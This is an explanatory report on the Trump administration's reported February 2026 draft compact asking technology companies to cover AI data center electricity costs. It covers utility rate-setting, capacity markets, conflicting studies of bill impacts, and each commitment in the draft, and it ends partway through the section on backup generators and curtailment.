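# The Trump administration's February 2026 draft compact on AI data center energy costs

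## How the cost of powering a data center reaches household bills

The Trump administration's draft compact on AI data center energy costs was an unsigned, voluntary agreement under which large technology companies would keep their data centers from raising household electricity prices, straining water supplies or weakening the grid. Cai, Plautz and Bikales (2026) reported its contents on 9 February in the Politico article *White House eyes data center agreements amid energy price spikes*. On 4 March, companies signed a shorter text, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the administration extended in July to utilities, developers and 23 governors. A bill based partly on the pledge passed the House in September, then stalled in the Senate.

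A data center is a building full of computer servers. About half of its electricity runs the computers and roughly another 40% cools them, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a primer for Congress. Data centers have existed for decades, but they now affect other people's bills because of their size. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) dates the change to 2023, when companies began developing sites that would draw hundreds of megawatts (MW), as much as the city of Cleveland. A Department of Energy study cited in the primer estimated that data centers used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024 and projected that their share would reach 9.5% to 15.3% by 2030.

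Most data centers buy power from the local utility, over the same lines and from the same mix of power plants as everyone else. The utility therefore pays for serving them out of the same accounts it uses to calculate household rates, and a regulator has to make a deliberate effort to keep those costs out of the rates.

### The parts of a bill

Power plants generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and low-voltage distribution lines bring it to homes. A household's bill covers all three, plus smaller items such as help for low-income customers. The American Public Power Association, which represents utilities owned by local governments, estimates that on average generation makes up 58% of the cost of electricity, distribution 29% and transmission 13%. The split varies a good deal. For customers of PSE&G, a New Jersey utility, Third Way's *Electricity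 Prices in New Jersey* gives 49% for generation, 22% for distribution and 24% for transmission.

In 2025 American households paid an average of 17.30 cents per kilowatt-hour and industrial customers paid 8.62 cents, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *Factors affecting electricity prices*. Factories pay less because they take power in bulk at high voltage and need little of the local network of poles and wires, while homes need all of it and use little energy over which to spread its cost. A big data center resembles a factory in this respect, so a low price per kilowatt-hour does not prove that anyone is subsidizing it.

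### How a state commission sets rates

A for-profit utility holds a monopoly on delivering power in its territory. In return, a state public utility commission approves what the utility charges its ratepayers, meaning anyone who pays it for electricity. The utility begins the main proceeding, called a rate case, by filing its accounts and requesting a total sum called the revenue requirement. This sum covers operating costs, depreciation, taxes and a permitted return on the capital the utility has invested. That return is the utility's profit, so it can earn more by building more.

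Once the commission has settled the total, it divides it among classes of customers (residential, commercial, industrial). *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. Staff at the consultancy E3 wrote the report, and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for it. Analysts first sort each cost by function, as generation, transmission, distribution or customer service, and then identify what drives it. Fuel costs depend on how much energy customers use. The cost of a transmission line depends on demand at the busiest hours, because planners size the grid for the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights. Billing costs depend on the number of customers. Finally, the analysts assign each cost to the classes according to their energy use, peak demand or number of customers, and the commission approves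 charges that should bring in each class's share.

The underlying principle is cost causation, which holds that customers should pay what it costs to serve them. It works well for equipment that has a single user. In an example from the University of Florida, a data center should clearly pay for a 50-yard line from the substation to its building. But if the substation itself needs an upgrade to handle the extra load, everyone will probably share the cost, because everyone uses the substation.

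Martin and Peskoe reviewed nearly 50 state proceedings on data center rates and came away skeptical of the process. They argue that the utility supplies most of the evidence, that experts disagree about how to divide costs, and that many data centers take power under individual contracts that commissions keep confidential and approve in short orders with little analysis. Beer and colleagues reply that regulators do see the confidential terms and check whether the revenue covers the added cost. Even if they are right, outsiders cannot verify the result. Rates also typically change only every few years, so a formula that suited slow, scattered growth can stay in force while a few enormous customers arrive.

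### What Washington decides and what the states decide

Under the Federal Power Act of 1935, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states and wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2026), retail rates, the choice of power plants and the siting of facilities are mostly outside federal authority, and state and local regulators are responsible for ensuring there is enough generation. State commissions mostly don't regulate city-owned utilities or rural cooperatives, which are overseen by local governments or the cooperatives' own boards. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a data center of any size has counted as a retail customer under state oversight, like a steel mill, because it uses its power instead of reselling it.

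In some states, one utility owns everything from the power plant to the meter, and the state commission reviews all of it. Elsewhere, independent companies own the plants and sell power into regional markets under FERC's rules. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states from Virginia to Illinois, runs the largest of these markets. In Ohio, one of those states, generation charges come from PJM's markets, transmission charges come from formulas that FERC approves, and distribution charges come from the state commission's own rate cases, according to *Electricity Costs Explained* (2026).

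A state commission must let a utility recover the costs that FERC has approved, but it can choose which customers pay them. FERC therefore decides how much a utility owes for a regional transmission line, and the state decides how much of that households pay, but neither has to consider who made the line necessary.

FERC partly closed this gap on 18 June 2026, when it told the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or change their rules for large loads, the customers big enough to need their own planning. Its order to California's operator, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), suggested a threshold of 50 MW and called for standard agreements under which such customers' suppliers would cover more of the cost of grid work. The law firm White & Case notes that FERC declined to claim any new power over connecting large loads, and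 another firm, Linklaters, says FERC's orders do not bind utilities outside the regional markets. The same division of power limited what the White House could achieve by agreement with technology companies. Cai and colleagues observed that parts of the draft could not work until grid operators, state regulators and utilities set rules or wrote contracts.

### Four routes from a new data center to other bills

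Arguments about data centers often confuse cost shifts with rate impacts. A cost shift occurs when one group of customers causes a cost and another pays it. A rate impact is any change in what people pay. Beer and colleagues stress that a new customer can raise everybody's rates without any cost shift, provided that each group pays for what it causes. The distinction matters for policy because a rule that prevents all cost shifts can still leave bills higher.

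The cost of powering a data center reaches household bills most directly through network upgrades, the work on the shared grid that a new customer makes necessary. Martin and Peskoe describe a contract that FERC approved in December 2024. Under it, the data center would pay immediately for the equipment linking it to the grid, while the utility, AES, would include the cost of upgrading existing transmission facilities in the rates all its customers pay.

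The same thing happens on a regional scale. In December 2023 PJM approved $5 billion of transmission projects, citing power plant retirements and data center growth, mainly in Virginia. It split half the cost among utilities by their share of regional demand and the other half by a computer estimate of who would benefit. Maryland's utilities received about 10% of the bill, and Martin and Peskoe calculate that those utilities assign an average of 66% of transmission costs to households. That would leave Maryland households with about $330 million. This method can be defended on the grounds that a new line makes the whole region's supply more reliable, and PJM's simulation does show benefits outside Virginia. Martin and Peskoe accept that there are some, but object that PJM designed the formula for lines with broad public benefits, not for lines built for a handful of customers.

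Another risk is that a utility must commit money to grid equipment before it knows whether the customer will come, because the equipment usually takes several years longer to build than a data center does. If the customer never arrives, leaves early or uses less power than planned, the equipment becomes a stranded cost that the remaining ratepayers normally pay off. Developers may also ask several utilities for service at once to see which can deliver first, and forecasters can then count one building several times. Lawson and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis in which Goldman Sachs expected only 50% to 60% of the data center capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to open on time.

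The usual protection is a minimum charge, which requires a customer to pay for a set share of its contracted power even if it uses less. That share is typically 70% to 90%, according to Beer and colleagues. A minimum charge protects customers of the utility that collects it, but it may not protect customers of neighboring utilities. When AEP Ohio proposed one, other utilities in the region objected that PJM would still charge them part of the cost of any transmission line AEP built for data centers that never opened.

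Data centers can also raise bills through market prices, even if the utility builds nothing. In a wholesale energy market, the grid operator accepts offers from power plants, cheapest first, until it has enough to meet demand. The last plant it needs sets the price for all of them, and higher demand means a more expensive last plant. Many regions also run a capacity market, an auction in which the grid operator pays suppliers to be available in a future year. Utilities must buy enough capacity there to cover their customers' expected peak demand plus a reserve. When a data center adds to that peak and supply is tight, the auction price rises for every buyer, including utilities with no data centers. A data center might also raise prices without buying from the market, by taking the output of an existing plant that used to sell there. Beer and colleagues expect these increases to fade as new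 plants open, but note that permits and delays in connecting plants to the grid can slow this.

A new data center can also lower other customers' bills. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, because it has to pay for its power lines however much they are used, and most of the year those lines have spare capacity. A customer that draws power steadily day and night helps pay for the lines, and if it pays the utility more than it adds to the utility's costs, everyone else's share falls. This requires the new equipment to cost less per unit of demand than the old system did. The industry favors this argument, and the arithmetic is sound, but studies of actual bills are needed to show how often the condition is met. Martin and Peskoe accept that a data center could in theory overpay and so subsidize the public, but they doubt that a utility could attract one on those terms.

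### A worked example

The following grid is invented, with round numbers, to show how these effects compare. Its customers have a peak demand of 5,000 MW, and its fixed costs are $1,000 million a year, or $200,000 for each megawatt. A company contracts for a 500 MW data center. To serve it, the utility installs shared equipment that costs another $48 million a year, which brings the total to $1,048 million. The commission divides all of this by peak demand, so the other customers pay

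$1,048 million × 5,000 ÷ (5,000 + the megawatts for which the data center pays).

| What happens (invented example) | Megawatts the data center pays for | Data center pays per year | Other customers pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | 0 | $0 | $1,000 million |
| It arrives in full | 500 | $95 million | $953 million |
| It never arrives | 0 | $0 | $1,048 million |
| It draws and pays for only 100 MW | 100 | $21 million | $1,027 million |
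| A minimum charge makes it pay for 425 MW | 425 | $82 million | $966 million |

If the data center uses all the power the company contracted for, the other customers save $47 million a year, even though they help pay for equipment they did not need. They save because the new equipment is cheap relative to the old system; if it cost $100 million a year instead of $48 million, they would save nothing. If the data center never uses any power, the other customers owe the whole $48 million. They break even if it uses 240 MW, a little under half of the contracted amount.

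The minimum charge in the last row is 85% of the contract. It preserves most of the saving no matter how little power the data center draws, as long as the company stays in business and pays. Utilities ask for deposits and exit fees in case it does not.

The 100 MW row also applies to a data center that runs at 500 MW all year but drops to 100 MW for the single hour when the system peaks. Many large customers pay for shared infrastructure according to their demand in that hour, so other customers would still pay $1,027 million. Martin and Peskoe count this as a way of shifting costs. But if the utility had known in advance that it could rely on the cut, it might never have needed the new equipment, and other customers would then have paid about $980 million, less than before the data center came.

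Now add the capacity market. Suppose the data center's demand helps to raise the auction price by $100 per megawatt for each day of the year. The other customers still need their 5,000 MW, so they pay

5,000 MW × $100 × 365 days = $182.5 million a year more.

That is almost four times the $47 million they saved in the best case. A rise of about $26 per megawatt-day would have canceled that saving.

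Making the data center pay for its own upgrades does not solve this. If the company covers the entire $48 million and its share of the old fixed costs, the other customers' part of the fixed costs falls to $909 million, but the higher capacity price brings their total to about $1,092 million, $92 million more than at the start. The data center also pays the higher capacity price on its own 500 MW, and the extra money goes to the owners of power plants. The data center may still have shifted a cost, because Beer and colleagues count a new load's wider effects on the system among the costs it should cover, and here nobody has charged it for the increase in other customers' bills that its demand helped cause.

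Only measures that change the market price, or who pays it, affect this part of the bill. New power plants can lower the price if they open in time, and data centers can lower it by reliably cutting their use at peak demand. A state commission could also assign the higher market costs to the data centers whose demand raised them, but Martin and Peskoe write that commissions rarely do this.

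## The dispute over data centers and bills before the draft, 2025 to early February 2026

American household electricity prices hardly moved in the late 2010s. The average then rose from 13.1 cents per kilowatt-hour in the year to October 2020 to 17.1 cents in the year to October 2025, according to *Retail rate trends in the US* (DeCourcey and Saraswat, 2026). The steepest increases came in 2022 and 2023, before many of the new giant data centers had opened. Prices kept rising after that, by about 6.5% between May 2024 and May 2025, according to Axios' *Electricity costs rise amid data center boom* (2025). The changes differed widely between states, and prices rose 36.3% in Maine but fell 17.7% in Nevada.

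How much data centers affected electricity bills became a political question during 2025. Four studies published between March 2025 and February 2026 had findings that look incompatible.

### Evidence that households were paying

Politico's report on the draft compact cited Martin and Peskoe, of Harvard Law School, for the claim that consumers were paying for grid equipment that serves data centers. Their March 2025 paper draws on the files of state rate proceedings, 40 of which concerned individual contracts between utilities and data centers.

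In one of their clearest cases, Virginia's largest utility asked permission in July 2024 to build a $23 million project for a new data center. The state commission's staff concluded that the project would probably not be needed at that time without the data center. The utility still planned to recover the money through its general transmission charges, about half of which households pay. Martin and Peskoe also describe a lawsuit that exposed internal documents from Duke Energy, a large utility in the Southeast. Duke had offered one big customer a contract with a $325 million discount and planned to raise other customers' rates to make up for it. That customer was not a data center, but the case is evidence that utilities have an incentive to shift costs onto other customers and that this is hard to detect without a court order.

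The paper does not estimate how much any of this adds to a typical bill, which would be hard to do because the contracts are confidential. Its subtitle states that ratepayers "are paying for Big Tech's power", but the text is more careful in places and says that contracts could be moving costs to the public. The paper shows that the ordinary rules allow costs to be passed on to the public, and gives examples of this happening. It can't show whether the money data centers contribute to the shared system outweighs those costs.

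A 2025 Bloomberg News analysis examined wholesale electricity prices at tens of thousands of locations, using data from the company Grid Status. Grid operators calculate a separate price for each location because congested power lines can keep cheap electricity from reaching some areas. Bloomberg found that prices at some locations near data centers were as much as 267% higher than five years earlier, according to Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025).

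The 267% increase is the top of the range and doesn't indicate how much prices rose at a typical location. Being near a data center is also weak evidence of cause, since local prices also depend on fuel costs, plant closures and line outages, and the comparison starts in 2020, when the pandemic had depressed demand. Tom's Hardware's *Data center boom sends some wholesale electricity prices soaring up to 267%* notes that higher wholesale prices may not reach consumers. Bloomberg did find residents whose bills had jumped, including a man living on disability payments whose electricity costs rose 80% in three years. Such cases show hardship, but a household's bill also depends on how much power it uses and on the other charges in its rate.

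### Evidence that growing demand lowered prices

The most careful statistical work came from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with funding from the Department of Energy. Wiser, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, compared the 48 contiguous states to see what went along with price changes between 2019 and 2024. The consultancy Brattle (2025) contributed to a companion report. In simplified form, the statistical model was

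change in price = a + b × growth in demand + effects of six other factors + c × earlier price trend + error.

Here b measures how prices changed in states where demand grew faster, after accounting for the other factors. The price is the inflation-adjusted average across all customers. The other factors include rooftop solar, state requirements to buy renewable power, exposure to natural gas prices and a separate term for California, where wildfire costs raised prices more than twice as much as in any other state.

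A 10% increase in a state's demand was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, with a standard error of 0.1 cents. The model's estimate fell within half a cent of the actual price change in 38 of the 48 states, which is good for such a simple model. Wiser and colleagues explain that much of utilities' spending went toward repairing or replacing old poles and wires, a fixed cost that new demand helps to cover.

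This is evidence against the idea that demand growth must raise prices, but it is weaker evidence about how data centers affect household prices. The model counts all growth in demand, whether from a data center, a factory or an oil field, and it has only 48 observations. More importantly, when Wiser and colleagues looked at residential prices alone, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They note that commercial customers led the growth and that the usual methods of dividing costs had tended to favor large customers, which is consistent with Martin and Peskoe's argument.

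The utilities' report appeared on 2 February 2026, a week before the draft became public. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for all US investor-owned electric companies, commissioned it from the consultancy Charles River Associates. These companies gain from building for data centers, and Martin and Peskoe accuse them of shifting the costs. The report's argument should therefore be checked closely, though the underlying figures are public.

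DeCourcey and Saraswat, who wrote the report, used federal data to find the states where residential rates had risen most over five years. They then checked utilities' annual financial filings to see which costs had gone up there. In New York and New England, the increases came mainly from the price of power that utilities buy from the market. At one unnamed utility, total costs rose from 18.5 to 22.6 cents per kilowatt-hour between 2019 and 2024, and purchased power accounted for more than half of the increase. In California, the main cause was wildfires, on which the three largest utilities spent more than $40 billion in five years. DeCourcey and Saraswat conclude that data centers did not trigger the increases, "with one exception", because few very large ones were operating yet and most were being built elsewhere.

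A comparison of states shows that data centers cannot be the main reason American electricity became more expensive after 2020. Their effect should be clearer in Virginia than in most states, but Virginia's residential rate rose by 3.1 cents over the five years, less than the national average increase of 4 cents. Rates rose by 11.8 cents in California and 10.4 cents in Maine.

PJM, however, is a larger exception than the phrase suggests. Of the 14 states whose rates rose by more than the national average, six (Illinois, Ohio, Delaware, Pennsylvania, Maryland and New Jersey) are wholly or partly in PJM. Data centers did not cause all of their increase, but the report covers these states in about a page, compared with several pages for California and the Northeast.

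The trade association's publicity also went further than its consultants did. Edison Electric Institute's *New Analysis Finds US Electricity Rates Have Remained Stable* said that rates had largely tracked inflation over the past five years. DeCourcey and Saraswat make that comparison from 2016–17 onward, a period that includes several flat years, and say that the national average "increased significantly" over the last five years. Both documents stress that 34 states had below-average increases. That offers limited reassurance, because a few very large increases can raise the average above most states' increases even if everyone is paying more.

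The report confidently predicts that new contract terms for large customers, such as minimum payments and exit fees, will protect other customers. It does not test how well these terms have worked, and most were too new to test.

### Why all four can be right

The studies disagree partly because they measured different prices. As a hypothetical example, suppose the wholesale price at one point on the grid rises from 3 cents to 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, an increase of 267%. A utility that buys a tenth of its power there at the going price will see its average cost rise by 0.8 cents. If it sells a quarter of the state's electricity, the state average rises by 0.2 cents. Bloomberg would report a large increase that anyone working with state averages could easily miss.

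Martin and Peskoe were also looking for cost shifts, while the Berkeley researchers were measuring rate impacts. A household's bill can fall even while it pays some costs that other customers caused. People who believe customers should pay for the costs they cause will object to this, unlike those who care only about the size of the bill.

The Berkeley analysis stops in 2024, and the worst price shock linked to data centers came in 2025. Wiser and colleagues acknowledge this, citing the mid-Atlantic capacity auctions as proof that a burst of demand can raise retail prices quickly. Their model covers a period when much of the country had spare grid capacity. In a later presentation, *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, Wiser (2025) said the effect "could go either way," estimated that another 100 gigawatts of data center demand was possible by the mid-2030s, and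 warned that some regions were already running short of affordable supply.

In PJM, the capacity price rose from $29 to $270 per megawatt-day in a single auction. Expected data center demand was one of several causes. Everyone in a given PJM zone pays the same capacity price, but how much of the increase reached households depended largely on whether their utility owned power plants. Pennsylvania and Maryland, where utilities buy power from the market, had the largest rate increases in the country between 2024 and 2025, according to DeCourcey and Saraswat, partly because of capacity prices. Customers of Dominion Energy, which owns plants, felt little of the 798% increase in its area's capacity price.

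The utilities' consultants and the Berkeley researchers both accepted that data centers had helped push up prices in PJM, and Martin and Peskoe had warned in general terms that a surge in data center demand would raise prices. The dispute was over whether the same thing would happen elsewhere. DeCourcey and Saraswat say that PJM's circumstances do not apply in other places. That is true of its particular auction rules, but shortages of power plants and transmission lines can occur under any rules, and Wiser's presentation treats PJM as a warning for other places.

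### Wright's North Dakota example

Energy Secretary Chris Wright argued in a Politico podcast interview in February 2026 that electricity demand can grow without raising prices. His main example was North Dakota, where demand had grown by roughly 35% in five years. "And their nominal price of electricity has not gone up", Wright said, adding that the price had fallen meaningfully after adjusting for inflation. Cai and colleagues quoted these remarks in their article on the draft.

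The claim about real prices is well supported. Wiser's presentation lists North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska as states where demand rose greatly while inflation-adjusted prices fell. North Dakota's average price in 2024 was under 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, among the lowest in the country.

Wright's claim about nominal prices, the ones printed on the bill, is wrong for households. DeCourcey and Saraswat's state figures show North Dakota's residential rate rising by 1.3 cents over the five years to October 2025, the second-smallest increase among the 48 states they covered, after Iowa's. The North Dakota News Cooperative's *North Dakota’s delicate electricity price balance faces challenges* gives a much larger increase, nearly 30% between 2020 and 2024. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since a 1.3-cent rise could only be 30% if households had been paying about 4 cents to begin with.

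Wright may have been thinking of the average price across all customers, which can fall without any customer's rate changing. If a state sells half its electricity to households at 11 cents and half to industry at 7 cents, the average is 9 cents. If new industrial customers then increase total sales by 35%, the average drops to about 8.5 cents. A similar shift probably explains part of the fall in North Dakota's average, and it could affect the all-customer average in the Berkeley model as well. It is not the full explanation, because Wiser also found that utilities with a lot of commercial and industrial growth cut the prices they charged those customers. Residential customers, in Wiser's words, "were not harmed", which is a more modest result than the one Wright described.

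By the time of the interview, even the all-customer average had started to rise. It was 8.24 cents in November 2025, 6.9% more than a year earlier, according to YCharts' *North Dakota Electric Utility Retail Price*, which republishes federal data. WDAY Radio's *North Dakota electricity costs rising, officials cite increased demand for power* reported that officials blamed data centers, whose need for power and transmission was congesting the lines.

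North Dakota also had advantages that other states could not copy. Wiser credits its abundant, cheap energy, which let utilities serve new customers at little extra cost. Data centers were also only part of the growth. In the west of the state, North Dakota Living's *Balancing supply and demand* attributes rising demand to oil, gas and pipelines. The example shows that a state can add a great deal of demand without hurting households, but it gives little guidance for Maryland or New Jersey, where utilities had to buy from a market that was already short of supply.

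### How the politics moved

Voters were objecting to data centers while researchers still disagreed about their effect on bills. Over the year to January 2026, residential electricity prices rose by 12% to 16% in Virginia, Illinois and Ohio, all centers of the industry, according to a summary of press reports on Slashdot. In December 2025 three Democratic senators opened an inquiry into whether technology companies were raising household bills. Latitude Media's *Microsoft to pay its own way for power hungry data centers* describes the companies struggling to win approval for new sites from residents who worried about bills and water and resented tax breaks for some of the richest companies in the world.

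President Trump, who had championed the construction boom, took up the complaint on 12 January 2026. He wrote on Truth Social that the companies building data centers must "pay their own way" (Roy, 2026, *Trump Says Microsoft Will Make Changes on Data Centers*). He said the White House was working with the industry to ensure that Americans "don't 'pick up the tab'" for the industry's power use, and that Microsoft would go first.

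Microsoft published its plan the next day. Its president, Brad Smith, said the plan had been in preparation since September, so the post cannot have prompted it. Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) rejects the argument that AI is so beneficial that the public should help pay for its electricity, calling this "both unfair and politically unrealistic" when technology companies are so profitable. The plan makes five promises, covering electricity, water, local jobs, taxes, and training and nonprofits.

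On electricity, Microsoft said it would ask utilities and state commissions to charge it rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, including new infrastructure. It would tell utilities early how much power it expected to need and contract for it in advance. It said it already paid for the transmission and substation improvements its expansion required and would continue to do so. It cited Wisconsin as a model, where it was supporting a special rate for "Very Large Customers". It had already contracted for 7.9 gigawatts of new generation in the Midwest's regional market, more than twice what it was using there.

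The water promises are more specific. Microsoft would improve the water efficiency of the data centers it owns by 40% by 2030, return more water to each local district than it withdrew, and publish its water use for every region of the country where it has data centers. Efficiency means water used relative to the amount of computing or power, so total use could still grow if the company builds fast enough. The promise to return water is meant to offset that growth through projects such as repairing leaks in city pipes and restoring wetlands.

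Microsoft promised not to ask municipalities to reduce their local property tax rates when it buys land or proposes a data center, and to pay its "full and fair share" of local property taxes. It did not mention state sales tax exemptions in that promise. Press accounts made the promise sound broader. Cai and colleagues wrote that Microsoft would no longer accept any local tax breaks. The promise was still a change for Microsoft, which had taken tax abatements in Ohio and Iowa.

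The plan was a statement of intent, with no penalty if Microsoft falls short. Microsoft can ask a commission for a higher rate, but the commission decides. The plan applies to data centers that Microsoft builds, owns and operates, not to space it rents from others. It also doesn't offer to compensate households if Microsoft's demand raises the market price of power, and such price increases were the main problem in PJM. E&E News' *Trump wants data centers to pay for power* said at the time that it was unclear how much such commitments would change household bills. Other companies, including Meta, said they were already paying their full costs.

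Later that month, the White House joined the governors of the PJM states in urging the grid operator to hold down capacity prices and make data centers pay for new plants. The administration continued to say publicly that data centers could bring prices down. But Wright conceded in the podcast interview that people were skeptical and said the government was talking to all the large developers about how they could help stop the current price increases.

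In the weeks before the draft became public, members of at least six state legislatures introduced bills to pause or restrict new data centers, according to PYMNTS's *White House Eyes Voluntary Agreement with AI Companies on Data Center Costs* (2026). New York's bill would impose a three-year moratorium while regulators worked out how to limit the effect on electricity and gas rates. The others were in Maryland, Georgia, Oklahoma, Virginia and Vermont, so the bills came from both strongly Republican and strongly Democratic states. None of the six had become law, but a moratorium in Virginia alone would have affected one of the industry's main locations. PYMNTS's interpretation was that the administration hoped a voluntary agreement would head off such measures while construction continued.

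## What the draft compact reported on 9 February 2026 said

### How the text became known

Politico published its report at 3:20 p.m. Eastern time on 9 February, according to a footnote in an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, *Federal and State Policymakers Target AI Data Centers* (2026). Cai and colleagues had obtained a draft of the compact and cited two anonymous administration officials. The administration wanted some of the world's largest technology companies to commit publicly to the compact and hoped to launch it at a White House event.

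The article named OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta as possible signatories. None immediately responded to Politico, and it was unclear which companies had agreed or even been invited. A White House official called the draft "outdated and no longer accurate" but did not specify what had changed. Taylor Rogers, a White House spokesperson, said on the record that top companies were working with Trump to cover the cost of their power and that more news would follow.

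About two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Trump Seeks Vows From Tech Firms to Cover Data Center Costs* (2026) reported from its own sources that officials were pressing executives to sign "non-binding compacts" on the cost of power and infrastructure. Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, were among the companies in the talks. Bloomberg's report supports Politico's account of the main promise, but Politico's article is the only source for the detailed terms because the full text is not public.

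The date of the draft is unconfirmed. Hills's *White House Pushes Voluntary Data Center Pact* says the document was dated 9 February 2026, but it summarizes a Politico article that gives no date for the draft. Hills probably confused the draft's date with the article's. An official also called the draft outdated that day, which would be odd if it had just been written.

### The ten commitments

Cai and colleagues describe ten things that companies would promise. The table matches each of them to the cost or complaint it addresses.

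| What companies would promise | What it addresses |
|---|---|
| Pay 100% of the cost of new generation needed to serve their data centers | Higher market prices, and new power plants in utility rates |
| Sign long-term electricity contracts | Stranded costs |
| Pay for current and future transmission upgrades needed to connect new data centers | Network upgrades |
| Work with regulators on rates that protect households | Potentially every route by which costs reach bills |
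| Apply the principles to leased data centers too | Companies avoiding the terms by renting |
| Use noncritical backup generators in emergencies | Power shortages |
| Allow curtailment of new data centers, voluntarily | Power shortages, and possibly the cost of meeting peak demand |
| Be "water positive" | Strain on local water supplies |
| Set up AI education programs in nearby communities and public schools | Local opposition |
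| Follow best practices on noise, traffic and other disruption | Local opposition |

### Power plants and long-term contracts

The promise to pay for new generation was the core of the draft. In states where utilities own power plants, it would keep the cost of a plant built for a data center out of other customers' rates. In a market such as PJM's, it would add supply, which holds down the price for every buyer.

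How much it would help depends on what counts as the generation "needed" to serve a data center, and Politico reported no definition. A 500 MW data center that runs constantly uses about 4.4 million megawatt-hours a year. A company could pay for 2,000 MW of solar panels, which would generate about the same amount if they averaged a quarter of their maximum output. But the panels would produce nothing on a winter evening, when supply may be tightest. The company would have paid for as much energy as it used over the year, but its demand could still push up capacity prices.

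It is also unclear what a company would owe if it bought power from an existing plant. A nuclear station that already sells to the grid is not new generation, so a company that bought its whole output might owe nothing under this term, even though everyone else would have less supply. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), signed in March, is clearer and calls for "new or otherwise additive power plants". Additive generation is supply that would not have existed without the buyer's commitment.

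The promise is also limited because a company that agreed in 2026 to fund a new plant would not be refunding any costs from earlier capacity auctions. According to Argus Media, Joseph Bowring, head of PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributed $23 billion of the cost of PJM's last three capacity auctions, or 40% of the total, to data centers. He said those prices were locked in until 2028.

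Long-term contracts would need the right terms to protect other customers if a data center failed. Politico's account doesn't mention a minimum length, a minimum charge or a deposit. Without a minimum charge, a company could sign a 20-year contract and pay almost nothing if it never used the data center.

The contract's length matters because grid equipment lasts for decades. Suppose a utility spends $400 million on equipment for one data center and recovers the money in equal parts over 40 years. When a ten-year contract ends, $300 million is still outstanding, and if the company leaves, other ratepayers owe it unless a new customer takes over the site. Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 sets a ten-year minimum for users of 20 MW or more, according to Troutman Pepper Locke.

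### Transmission upgrades

Companies would pay the full cost of "any current or future transmission upgrades" required to connect new data centers to the grid. Read narrowly, this covers the line to the building and the equipment at the nearest substation, which large customers often pay for already. A broader reading would include every upgrade the grid needs because of the data center, even if the upgrade is two states away.

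The two readings differ by a great deal of money. *What to know about Trump’s AI deal* (Long and Behr, 2026) cites an estimate by Michael Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. He calculated that ratepayers in seven PJM states would be charged at least $3.1 billion for grid expansions serving data centers under PJM's 2025 spending plan, including $1.4 billion in Virginia. The estimate covers only these charges, not what the data centers contribute to the grid in return.

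The word "future" made this term more ambitious than most existing contracts and harder to apply. If a utility builds a line in 2031 that serves three data centers and a growing suburb, each company can argue that the others made it necessary. Sarah Friedman of the Better Data Center Project, which promotes community engagement in data center development, told Long and Behr that technology companies had tried to limit how much they pay toward their indirect costs to the grid. The broad reading would therefore have met resistance from the companies expected to sign.

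### "In every manner possible"

The draft's broadest promise was that companies would work with federal, state and local regulators to set power and transmission rates that, "in every manner possible", hold residential prices harmless and ideally reduce them. This went further than building new power plants, which might hold down market prices, because it could have shielded households from any remaining increase.

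But companies would be promising only to work toward a result. A company that argued for protective rates before a state commission and lost would still have kept its promise. The reported wording also covers only residential customers, so it leaves out small businesses and farms. And it applies only in "jurisdictions where data centers operate", although PJM spreads transmission and capacity costs across state lines.

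The larger difficulty is that nobody can tell whether a data center has harmed households without a baseline price. If households in a town pay 15 cents per kilowatt-hour when a data center opens and 18 cents five years later, they pay 3 cents more than before. But if the price would have reached 19 cents without the data center because the utility had to replace aging lines anyway, the data center has saved them a cent. If the price would have reached only 17 cents, it has cost them a cent. The old price is easy to look up, but the change since then also reflects fuel costs, storms and inflation. Comparing with the price households would have paid without the data center is closer to what "harmless" ought to mean, but that price has to be estimated, and each side in a rate case can hire an expert to produce an estimate.

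The signed pledge was similarly ambiguous. Abe Silverman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in Latitude Media's *Energy industry greets White House data center deal with a shrug*, wrote that the pledge might aim to put ratepayers where they would have been without the data center boom, or might exempt existing data centers altogether, "with plenty of options in between". The difference could be worth billions of dollars in PJM, where most of the price increase came from data centers that were already operating or in the forecasts.

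### Leased data centers

In one of the draft's stronger provisions, the commitments would apply to capacity that companies lease or operate in buildings owned by others, as well as to the data centers they own. Colocation companies, which rent out space, power and cooling, accounted for about 48% of US data center electricity use in 2024, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026). The hyperscalers' own buildings accounted for 36% to 40%. Microsoft's January plan, by contrast, covered only data centers that it builds, owns and operates.

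Troutman Pepper Locke expected the term to change leases. Tenants might require landlords to prove they complied, pay compensation for any breach, and share details of connection costs and backup power. Landlords would try to pass the extra costs back to tenants.

The term is less clear about data centers that several companies share. If a signatory rents a third of a data center and the other tenants have not signed, it might owe a third of the cost of a transmission upgrade, or the full cost if the upgrade would have been unnecessary without the signatory. The term would not apply to a data center that no signatory uses.

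### Backup power and curtailment

Data centers keep generators on site in case the grid fails. Under the draft, companies would coordinate with grid operators to use "noncritical" backup generation at new and existing facilities to support the grid in emergencies. During a winter storm in January 2026, Energy Secretary Wright had already called on grid operators to make this backup power available.

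The reported terms don't specify which generators are noncritical, what counts as an emergency or whether companies would be paid. Many backup generators burn diesel, and their air permits usually limit how long they may run. A company that agreed to help could therefore still need an environmental regulator's permission to run its generators.

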